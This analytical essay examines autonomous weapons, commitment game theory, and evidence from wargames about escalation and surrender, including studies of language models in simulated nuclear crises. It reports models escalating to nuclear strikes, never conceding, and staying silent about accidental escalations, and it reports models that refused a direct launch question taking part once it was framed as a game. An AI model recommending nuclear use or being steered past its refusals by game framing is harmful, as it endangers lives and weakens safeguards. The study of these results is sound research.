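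In this game, making a fight to the end less damaging raises the average damage. If each side loses *D* in such a fight, the same calculation gives *p* = 1/*D*. Suppose cheap machines cut *D* from 10 to 5. Each side then commits 20% of the time instead of 10%, so both commit and fight to the end 4% of the time instead of 1%. Each fight does half the damage, but there are four times as many, so the average damage doubles.

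### Secret commitments and races

These figures are for the case where both sides choose at the same time. If one side commits first and the other sees it, the other gives way and there is no fight. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps even before a crisis begins.

A race to commit is risky because news of a commitment takes time to arrive. Suppose each side commits at a random moment in the same 24 hours unless it has already learned that the other has done so. If the news takes an hour, both end up committed 8% of the time, and if it takes six hours, 44%. A side that stays out of the race gets −1, so racing is worthwhile for each side as long as the risk of both committing is below 10%. With a delay of an hour, both sides race and expect to lose about 0.8 each, although they could have had 0 by agreeing not to race.

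A secret commitment is worse still. Suppose the enemy thinks there is a 5% chance that a force can't stand down. Standing firm has the same payoffs as committing, so the enemy expects 0.45 if it stands firm and −0.05 if it gives way, and it stands firm. If the force really can't stand down, both sides get −10. The plot of *Dr. Strangelove* depends on this mistake, because the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that nobody can switch off and hasn't yet told the Americans.

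The same calculation shows that the enemy does better to give way once it puts the chance above 10%, so it doesn't need to be certain. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". His example is a climber roped to a companion. The climber could hardly make a believable threat to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip and drag them both down.

A driver in a game of chicken can show that he can't swerve by throwing out his steering wheel, but it is much harder for an army to show an enemy that its software has no stand-down. The army could announce that its robots can't stop and secretly keep a way to stop them, and the enemy knows this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked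 the same, and points out that there is no comparable test for what an AI system will do.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* warns that a country's politicians and commanders may have different ideas of what these weapons can do. A government could therefore enter a crisis with a force that can't stop and never mention it, because nobody had told its negotiators.

The enemy also has to be better off giving way, so a force that can't stop attacking is a poorer deterrent than one that merely can't retreat. Robots that defend a line and ignore anyone who doesn't cross it leave the enemy a safe choice. If the robots pursue a retreating force, the enemy's loss from giving way might rise from 1 to 8. It should then give way only if it thinks the chance that the robots can't stop is above 33%, rather than above 10%.

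### Speed and the first blow

Critics of autonomous weapons worry most about speed. The German researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in 2017 that when two autonomous forces face each other at close range, a malfunction or misread signal could start an exchange of fire before anyone understood what was happening. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but the damage from a war would be much harder to reverse.

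Whether a mistake escalates depends on how much fire each side returns, while the speed of the replies determines whether a person has time to step in. Suppose a robot fires one shot by accident, and the two sides take turns replying every ten seconds with one and a half times the fire they have just received. After two minutes, the latest reply is about 130 shots. If they reply with only four-fifths of what they received, the exchange dies out after about five shots in total. If the sides followed the first rule but took an hour over each reply, the exchange would take 12 hours to reach 130 shots, and someone would probably have contacted the other side by then.

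People don't always use that time well, but sometimes their judgement is the only safeguard. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and didn't report it as genuine. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues that replacing human empathy and intuition in such decisions will be "fundamentally destabilizing". Petrov's case supports him, though a programmer who anticipated the problem could also write a rule to treat reports of very small attacks as suspect.

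Autonomous forces may also increase the pressure to strike first. Two equal forces of 100 units each have an even chance of winning. If one destroys 20 enemy units before the other can respond, its chance rises to more than 99% under Lanchester's square law and to about 93% in one-on-one duels. Both sides can work this out, so each may attack because it fears the other is about to.

Being hit first is less disastrous for a force that can stand down, because it can stop fighting and keep what is left. If neither force can stop, the side hit first will probably lose everything. Hiding the machines or spreading them out reduces the harm of being hit first even more, since a surprise attack that destroys two units changes little.

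The danger is greatest if the targets include nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that armies could use autonomous weapons against nuclear weapons infrastructure. A government that feared losing its missiles this way might fire them early, even if the attack involved only small conventional drones.

### Why machines could calm a crisis

One argument that machines make conflict more stable is that destroying one usually kills nobody. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) compares these incidents and adds one from 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard,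 and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

Machines could also give people more time. A commander who loses a robot sentry can try to find out why, but a commander whose soldiers are under fire has to act at once. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a similar argument about nuclear weapons. AI might detect incoming missiles sooner and more accurately, and automatic retaliation would make a surprise attack less attractive. A leader who was sure they could retaliate would have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning.

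During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built something close to this, a system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. It monitored radiation, seismic activity and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who made the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz report that almost all scholars, including the relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing people from that decision.

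These advantages come from keeping people off the battlefield, not from taking decisions away from them. Losing a robot gives a leader time to think only if the other robots don't retaliate on their own, so a force that cannot stand down could lose much of the benefit of being uncrewed.

### Do people back down from an automated threat?

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments on this question. In 2023, they asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops. Everyone first read a vague warning. Half then read that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear attack and would make the final decision himself. The other half read that an AI system would launch a nuclear attack automatically, with a computer making the final decision.

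Participants found the automated threat more believable, putting the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher than when Putin kept control. They also put the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. Faced with the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11% when he kept control. In 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people but left out the sentences about who would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer clearly made them more willing to back down.

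The third experiment involved 117 British members of Parliament, who put the chance of a nuclear attack at roughly 39% whether or not the threat was automated. But support for defying Putin was about nine percentage points lower when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or thought backing down from one would be easier to justify. The effect is small at best, since the difference on the full seven-point scale was only 0.18. Making the threat explicit instead of vague made about twice as much difference as automating it.

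The experiments tested commitment under the conditions most likely to make it work. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, and they had no chance to commit in return. A real enemy might doubt the commitment or make one of its own. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes simulated nuclear crises between language models in which high credibility on both sides accelerated the conflict.

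The threat was also nuclear, and a few hundred robots that fight to the last unit are much less frightening. In the first experiment, explicit threats also increased public support for military spending and made people less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, whether or not the threat was automated. Russia might therefore win this crisis but face a stronger opponent in the next.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) again argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, but their 2025 study stresses that this is no reason for states to automate their launch systems. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a US law calls for keeping a human in nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Neither the law nor the agreement covers conventional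 robots.

### What happens after a machine is lost?

Lin-Greenberg provides the best evidence that losing a machine leads to less escalation than losing a crew. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone for four of the teams and a crewed MC-12 for the other three, who were told that all four people aboard had died.

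All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. If exactly three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, chance would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. "We are not going to war over a Predator," the members of one drone team agreed. The drone teams still wanted to respond, for example with sanctions or a show of force, because they feared that doing nothing would invite an attack on a crewed aircraft.

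The teams that lost an MC-12 never mentioned money, although the crewed MC-12 costs about $17 million and the Predator drone just over $4 million. Deaths don't explain the whole difference either, because when Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers, they chose milder responses on average to the loss of a drone even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had survived.

The teams responded to a single loss, had no live opponent, and were dealing with a remotely piloted aircraft, not an autonomous one. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if losses continue, especially for a country with few drones. He also reports that players in another of his wargames were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft. If losing a crewed aircraft led to strikes half the time and losing a drone only one time in 20, ten times as many shootdowns would lead to the same number of strikes.

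Leaders are more willing to use drones in disputes and less likely to retaliate when they lose them, according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, which describes Lin-Greenberg's book on the subject. Drones could therefore make clashes more common but keep each one smaller.

A RAND wargame published in 2020 shows how small clashes can add up. In the game, China, the United States and Japan all had many autonomous systems. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the American and Japanese players held naval exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, while China only watched. China's AI then recommended blockading one Japanese port with a single destroyer, which baffled the Americans.

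When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The Americans and Japanese responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China then fired missiles at their fleets.

This seems to contradict Lin-Greenberg's results, because the loss of machines led to an attack on people. But the cargo ship and aircraft were part of a campaign to cut off Japan's shipping, which matters far more than one reconnaissance drone. China may have thought the attacks were low-risk because nobody was aboard. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had caused inadvertent escalation, though the moves the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes show misunderstanding more clearly than speed. There was only one game, and it included autonomous systems,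 so the escalation might have happened without them.

RAND considered escalation least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. The American and Japanese side mostly used the first arrangement, which had the disadvantage of leaving China to decide when to escalate.

RAND also found that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, since an enemy that expects little retaliation for destroying a machine has less reason to leave it alone. A force that cannot stand down could make up for some of this by ensuring a fight, but only if the enemy knew about it and the force was strong enough to matter. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports on a wargame in which long-range underwater drones helped the United States in a conflict over Taiwan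 but were not decisive, and were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait.

Other recent games come closer to the question but don't settle it. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in which an automatic weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. But it compares the experts with language models, so it can't show whether they would have reacted differently to a human error. In 2023, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* randomly varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI across its national security agencies, but not whether the rival's weapons could stop.

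### Ending the war

There is much less evidence about how such forces affect the end of a war. Lin-Greenberg's teams stopped after planning their first response. RAND's game ended when the Americans and Japanese moved their damaged fleets out of missile range and China declared victory. If those fleets had been machines ordered to hold their position, with no way to stand down, they would have stayed under fire. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding rivals' signals meant to calm a conflict.

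In theory, a force that can't give up could sometimes shorten a war, because an enemy that knows the force will never quit has a reason to concede early. This works only if someone on the enemy's side can still concede. If the enemy's force can't stand down either, both sides end up in the outcome worth −10, and neither government can act on what it has learned.

Once fighting has started, the commitment never to give up has failed to prevent it, and the owner may want to be able to stop the force. The owner could have kept a secret command to stand down, but an enemy who suspected it existed would have had less reason to believe the threat.

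## What do AI agents do when they are losing?

In the best-known experiment on this question, language models that were losing a simulated war never surrendered or made even a symbolic concession. The rules gave a losing side almost nothing to gain by conceding, which weakens the result as evidence that the models are unwilling to concede. Other AI agents do give up. For example, AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, resigned hopeless games because its designers had given it a way to resign and a rule for when to do so.

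### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each language model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The study had not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

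Each turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time.

The models picked from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Zero meant returning all forces to where they were before the crisis. Eight actions had negative numbers, and the mildest of these was a symbolic gesture of restraint. Others included proposing a ceasefire, withdrawing from forward outposts and pulling back 50 kilometres behind the border.

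The models made about 650 choices and never picked any of these eight options. The most conciliatory action they took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that the models would reduce the violence "but never actually give ground". This is slightly too strong, because an army that has advanced gives ground by returning to where it started, although a losing side concedes nothing by asking for its old positions back.

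Territory decided who won. In each turn, the side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, with some adjustments for nuclear weapons. A side won outright when the balance reached five points in its favour. Payne's table lists 19 outright wins in 21 games, though his text gives 86%, which would be 18. In the remaining games, the side ahead when time ran out won.

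A losing side could recover quickly by escalating. In the game between two copies of Claude, one was 3.95 points behind by the fifth turn. Two turns later it threatened its opponent's cities with nuclear attack, while the opponent made a lesser nuclear threat, and the copy that had been behind won outright. Payne's table lists eight games in which the winner came from behind.

But escalation rarely made the opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, which include threats. For actions at or above a limited nuclear strike, the figure is 18% in one part of the paper and 14% in another.

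### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had only a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games but six of eight with a deadline.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly avoided nuclear weapons and let its opponents advance. When it played against a copy of itself, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and the game ran for all 40 turns while one side slowly lost ground. GPT-5.2 often kept losing without escalating much or conceding, so Payne's summary that losing models "escalated or died trying" doesn't describe these games well.

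The agent crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in every game that had a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote, "We are currently behind, and there is no future turn to recover," then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. The rules encouraged this gamble because a narrow defeat on the last turn counted the same as a crushing one.

Even then, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, though Gemini did once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice by accident, because Payne had built in a 5 to 15% chance that a nuclear-level action would escalate further than the model intended. Such accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, but none did. They also mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression.

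It is hard to tell how much of GPT-5.2's change was due to the deadlines. If its six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would have been in games with deadlines only about 3% of the time. It also played Gemini more often in those games, but the difference in opponents doesn't explain the reversal, because against Claude alone it went from three defeats without deadlines to three wins with them.

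The stakes in the scenarios, and not just the deadlines, might have affected how the models behaved. In one deadline scenario, Payne told the models that defeat would mean the imprisonment or execution of their leadership. In another, he told them that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios. He also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in an earlier version of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. Comparing the two versions would be a much better way to isolate the deadline's effect, but the earlier one isn't in his list of open-ended games.

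*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) concludes that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough. This holds whether GPT-5.2's behaviour changed because of the deadlines or the stakes.

### Why did nobody concede?

Payne suggests two explanations. Training may have taught the models how to escalate but not to surrender, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation, however bad their position.

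The models wrote a lot about reputation, but Payne's prompts had told them to worry about it. One copy of Claude reasoned that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". In that type of scenario, Payne had warned the established power that backing down would trigger challenges around the world. In another, allies would reconsider their security commitments if a leader appeared weak. None of the seven scenarios described a concession that would leave the losing side better off.

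The leaders' assigned personalities also gave them reasons not to back down. One was a young president who had suffered early setbacks in foreign policy and worried about looking weak. The other had staked his reputation on challenging the established order and had a high tolerance for risk. Payne replies that the models played both roles and kept their distinctive styles. This is a good answer to the claim that the roles caused the differences between models, but it doesn't rule out that the roles caused what the models had in common.

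The victory rule is probably more important. Suppose the enemy launches a full-scale conventional assault, which has a value of 80. A side that replies in kind faces a gap of 0 and, under the basic rule, loses no territory. A side that makes a minimal concession (−5) loses territory in proportion to a gap of 85, and one that abandons its forward positions (−83) faces a gap of 163. Conceding preserves some forces by reducing the fighting, but only territory decides the winner.

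A losing side could propose a ceasefire, but the rules gave the enemy no way to accept it and end the game. Surrender ended the game immediately in defeat. A player who cared only about winning would have had almost no reason to pick any of the eight conciliatory actions, and a good reason to keep playing in the hope of a comeback. Although Payne hid the numbers, the models could see past actions and their results, so they could have worked out that stronger actions gained territory.

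The wording of the prompts may also have encouraged nuclear use. Payne's regime-survival prompt mentions the nuclear taboo but adds that when the alternative is national annihilation, "all options must be considered". In nick238's forum thread *Shall we play a game?*, a commenter relays a complaint that the published code calls nuclear options potentially "important strategic tools". This evidence is third-hand and comes from an anonymous forum. If the quotation is accurate, it could help explain why the models used nuclear weapons so readily, but it would explain little about why they never proposed a ceasefire.

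The small number of games is a weaker objection. Choices within a game depend on each other, so it is safer to count games than individual choices. If the models had a 13% chance of conceding something in any given game, they would still go 21 games without a concession about 5% of the time. The true rate of concessions could therefore be above zero, but it was probably low under these rules.

Payne's explanation about training may still be partly right. GPT-5.2 often chose restraint and lost territory as a result, so it wasn't simply trying to gain as much as possible. But it never proposed a ceasefire, even in games it was losing slowly. Its training may have taught it to avoid violence without teaching it to offer terms. Payne can't check this because he lacks access to the details of OpenAI's training.

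A better test would offer the losing side a settlement worth more than defeat, and would leave out the warnings about weakness. It would also include human players, because nobody knows whether people would have made concessions under Payne's rules.

### Do other tests offer a way out?

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues reported that most of the language models they tested in wargames escalated conflicts between invented countries, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine*, from the same year, found that models could be more aggressive in wargames than national security experts. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

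*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on how losing itself affects models' advice. Touchent asked nine models to advise a country in the final round of a board game about control of a resource. Their advice could range from 0 (pass) to 10 (a nuclear launch that would destroy the opponent and win the game with no possibility of retaliation). Touchent varied how much of the resource each side held, but kept the rules and the previous nine rounds fixed. The table shows the percentage of 30 runs with English prompts in which each model recommended a launch.

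| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 |

Some models clearly became more dangerous when they were losing, but not all did. Claude Opus launched only when it was losing. Claude Haiku launched less often when it was losing than when the sides were level. Five models launched in at least 79% of runs whatever their position, so losing could not raise their launch rate by much.

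Touchent's menu of actions had no option to surrender. A losing model could accept defeat by not launching, and Claude Opus did so in more than half of its runs with Japanese prompts. In one of those runs it wrote, in translation, "A nation that chooses genocide to win is not qualified for victory," but it still recommended action 8, a conventional military operation, rather than an end to the fighting.

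The results also depended heavily on wording. When Claude Sonnet was winning, adding an instruction to write all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to write it in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%, although the rest of the prompt was still in English. Because wording can change the launch rate this much, the rate from a single prompt can't measure a fixed trait of the model.

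*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with real countries in the decision-maker's role. Its crisis questions offered five answers, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons, so the models could hold back but couldn't concede. A version of Gemini chose nuclear weapons most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers. When the researchers asked each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions.

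The 1.9% is a share of choices, which partly explains why it is so far below the 95% of Payne's games in which tactical nuclear use occurred. His games contained about 31 choices on average. If every choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, 45% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the difference could come from the models, the scenarios or the reward for escalating.

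*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) comes closer to testing concession. In its diplomatic simulation, eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and other parties in a dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. In the theoretical game behind the simulation, Denmark can yield to pressure and Greenland can concede. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9% of the games the paper counted as clean, and only three of the eight models ever did so. When the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, all eight models became more escalatory, and peaceful outcomes became about half as likely.

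This suggests that models can reach a settlement in which one side gives up a great deal, but rarely do. It is weaker evidence about surrender, because Denmark and Greenland were resisting political pressure rather than losing a battle, and they had good reasons to refuse.

### A program that resigns

Go players normally resign when their position is hopeless. DeepMind built this into AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes the method. The program estimated its chance of winning as it played, and resigned if its estimates fell below a threshold.

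If the threshold is too high, the program resigns games it could still win, and if it is too low, the program wastes time on lost games. Once a program resigns, nobody finds out whether it would have won, so DeepMind turned off resignation in 10% of the practice games and played them to the end. This showed how often the program recovered after its estimates fell below the threshold. The system then adjusted the threshold automatically to keep the share of mistaken resignations below 5%.

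As an invented example, suppose that in 800 of 1,000 games played to the end, one side's estimate falls below a proposed threshold, and that side recovers to win 24 of them. Resigning at that threshold would have been a mistake 3% of the time. With a higher threshold, the estimate might fall below it in 900 games, and that side might recover to win 63. Resigning would then have been a mistake 7% of the time, so the program would give up too readily. The programmers needed games in which the program could not resign so that they could count these recoveries.

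AlphaGo Zero would have had no reason to learn to resign by itself. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, so resigning was worth exactly as much as losing a hundred moves later. DeepMind wanted it to resign because hopeless games wasted computing time. Likewise, a weapon will avoid wasting its owner's resources only if the owner penalizes that waste in its reward or imposes a rule from outside.

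An army could likewise use simulated battles to measure how often a losing force recovers. The measurement would be less reliable than in Go, where the rules never change and the program can see the whole board. Mistakes also have different consequences in war, where surrendering too early might expose a town and surrendering too late might destroy the force, so there is no reason to copy DeepMind's 5%.

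### Battles without an exit

Researchers often train teams of fighting agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced in a 2019 paper of that name. It uses small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it. The game's own software controls the enemy. A unit can move, stop or attack an enemy within range, and medical units can heal others. The battle ends when all the units on one side are dead or time runs out.

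The agents can learn to retreat, and backing away from a slower enemy while shooting at it is a useful tactic. But they can't leave the battle or offer to stop, and they get no bonus for winning if they run away until time runs out. The standard reward is for damaging the enemy, killing its units and winning. It includes no penalty for the team's own losses, which matter only because dead units can't earn more reward.

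Suppose a losing team has two units left. If they fight on, they will probably kill one more enemy, worth 10 points, and they have a 1% chance of victory, worth 200. Fighting on is therefore worth about 12 points, ignoring points for damage, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agents should fight until they die.

Suppose the designers also subtract 10 points for each unit the team loses. Fighting on is worth about 12 − 20 = −8, so the team would do better to leave. If the software has no action for leaving, the agents may learn to run away or hide, and the enemy may keep chasing them. If it has such an action but no penalty for losses, the agents have no reason to use it. Agents trained by reward need both the penalty and the action before they will learn to give up a losing fight.

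The penalty also has to be the right size. If it is too large, the agents may learn to leave every battle immediately. If leaving is worth more than losing but less than winning, they can learn which battles are worth continuing.

### From the game to the battlefield

Payne's models played national leaders and chose between policies described in words. The software in an autonomous weapon might instead choose where to fly and what to attack. Even if the same language model did both jobs, its refusal to propose a ceasefire in one game wouldn't show that it would ignore an order to stop firing.

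The StarCraft agents do something closer to controlling weapons, but they have never had to decide whether to surrender. They fight to the last unit because of the environment that people built for them. An army that trained drones in a similar simulator could unintentionally teach them to do the same.

Language models may also behave differently because they recognise a test as a game. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but took part once he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. The tests could therefore overstate how aggressive the models would be with real weapons. But a military user could describe a real operation in neutral or game-like terms, and the model might not distinguish it from a game.

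The rules of Go also end the game as soon as one player resigns, so the winner can't keep taking stones. A machine force that stops firing has no such guarantee, and the enemy could still destroy it even if its threshold for surrendering was perfectly chosen.

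## How could a fight between machines be stopped?

A side can stop its own machines by sending them an order or by building limits into them before launch, but the enemy can then go on destroying machines that no longer shoot back. For both forces to survive, the two sides have to stop together, but each can gain by cheating.

### An order to stop

The simplest method is for a commander to send a stand-down order. It fails if the radio link is down, which is when armies most want autonomous machines. An enemy might also forge the order, and if the forgery could shut down a whole force, the enemy would win the battle without further fighting.

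Digital signatures prevent most forgeries. The commander signs the order with a secret key, and each robot carries a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them, so capturing a robot doesn't help the enemy forge an order. Each order also needs a number or a timestamp so the enemy can't replay an old one. But stricter checks make it more likely that a genuine order fails. If two officers have to sign and one is dead, nobody can stop the force. Hiroo Onoda fought on until 1974 partly because he trusted only an order from his own commander.

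An army could reverse the default, so that its machines fight only while they keep receiving permission. Losing the link would then stop them, but an enemy who can jam the link could stop the whole force. Longer permits resist jamming better but let the fighting continue longer after a decision to stop. In the square-law battle of 100 units against 80, each unit destroys one enemy every ten minutes. If both governments decide to stop as soon as the shooting starts, but can do so only by letting the permits expire, the weaker side ends with about 61 units under two-minute permits and six under ten-minute permits.

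### Limits set before launch

The law on mines offers a precedent for built-in limits. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, besides its one-hour rule for drifting mines, prohibits anchored mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose and torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

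These rates would be too lax for robots that can move and search for targets, since a force of 1,000 could still have 100 armed robots after a month. But the approach is useful because testers can measure a failure rate without judging what the software understands.

Limits on area depend on the robot determining its position accurately. An enemy that sends false satellite navigation signals could make it stop early or fight outside its permitted area. Limits on ammunition are harder to defeat, though an enemy can use decoys to make the robot use up its ammunition. An enemy that knows a force's time limit can stay away until the limit expires.

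If one side's machines reach their built-in time limit first, the other side can destroy them. Built-in limits are therefore better at making a lost or forgotten force harmless than at ending a battle with both forces intact.

### A ceasefire between machines

No public protocol appears to let one machine force signal to another that it is standing down. Suppose two armies have agreed on such a protocol, and in the battle of 100 units against 80, the stronger side is down to 82 and the weaker side to 56.

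The weaker side begins by offering to stop at a stated time if the enemy holds its fire. It may only be stalling until reinforcements arrive. If it receives three new machines a minute, a ten-minute pause increases its force from 56 to 86, more than the enemy has. The stronger side would therefore want to keep firing until the details were settled, or insist that no reinforcements move.

The stronger side then has to authenticate the offer, to make sure it comes from someone who can commit the whole force and not from a faulty robot or a local commander whose neighbours will fight on. Enemies don't normally hold each other's public keys, so the governments would have to exchange them before a war or through a neutral country.

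The next step is to prove that the machines are inert. A message that the weapons are off proves little, because the same software could send it with the weapons on. Physical acts are better evidence. A ground robot could drop its ammunition and park in the open with its gun turned away, and a drone could land.

At this point the stronger side has the most to gain by cheating. It would lose another 22 machines by finishing the fight, but if the weaker side's 56 machines all disable themselves first, it can destroy them without losing any. The weaker side can reduce this temptation by disabling its machines in batches. After the first ten, the stronger side would still lose 14 machines by attacking the remaining 46, so cheating would save it only eight. The weaker side can wait for the stronger side to pull back before it disables the next batch, but it has no protection left once it has disabled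 the last one.

Some machines may not receive the ceasefire message and may keep shooting. If any stray shot ends the ceasefire, one faulty robot can restart the battle. But if both forces tolerate a few shots, each side can fire a few on purpose.

The weaker side can also cheat at the handover. If its 56 machines only appear inert, and destroy 30 of the enemy's 82 before the rest respond, they outnumber the enemy 56 to 52. The weaker side could also sabotage the machines it hands over. In June 1919, German crews sank 52 of the 74 warships that the Allies had interned at Scapa Flow under the armistice. A robot could wipe its own software, or transmit the location of the depot where the enemy stores it.

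*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a software agent to avoid being the only one to stop. Each agent proposes its next action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. The proposals bind the agents only if all of them commit. This works in simulation because the environment enforces the commitments, but two armies would need some other means of enforcement.

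### The law on machines that stop

The laws of war don't oblige the winner to spare machines that have stood down. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects persons, so a robot can't qualify as hors de combat. A machine that has stood down usually remains a lawful target because its owner could switch it on again.

A captured robot becomes war booty, so the state that captured it owns it and may use it without paying for it. This gives the winner a selfish reason to hold its fire, since 56 working robots are worth more than 56 wrecks. The loser may program its robots to destroy themselves on capture so that the winner can't have them, but then the winner gains little by sparing them.

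The ban on perfidy also seems not to cover robots that pretend to be inert and then destroy other robots, because they don't kill, injure or capture any person, and an inert robot has no protected status to feign. If they kill soldiers who come to collect them, only the second reason applies. A formal ceasefire would give the victim a stronger legal complaint. The Hague Regulations let a side denounce an armistice after a serious violation, but this only allows it to resume fighting.

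Naval customs assume a crew. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by legal and naval experts, exempts surrendered ships from attack. Someone ashore could signal surrender for an uncrewed ship, but there would be no crew to protect and nobody aboard to obey a boarding party. It is also unclear whether such a vessel counts as a warship, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline.

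### Programs that read each other

If neither side can trust the other's promises, each could make its own promises depend on what the other's software will do. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how this could work.

Suppose two armies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each chooses once between standing down and firing. If both stand down, each gets 3 points. If both fire, each gets 2. If only one fires, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each army does better by firing whatever the other does, so both fire and get 2.

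Now suppose that each army submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before acting. Tennenholtz's program amounts to this:

*If the other program is identical to this one, stand down. Otherwise, fire.*

If both armies submit this program, both stand down and each gets a payoff of 3. If one army submits anything else, the other's program fires, and the army that deviated gets at most 2. Neither can gain by changing only its own program, so this is an equilibrium.

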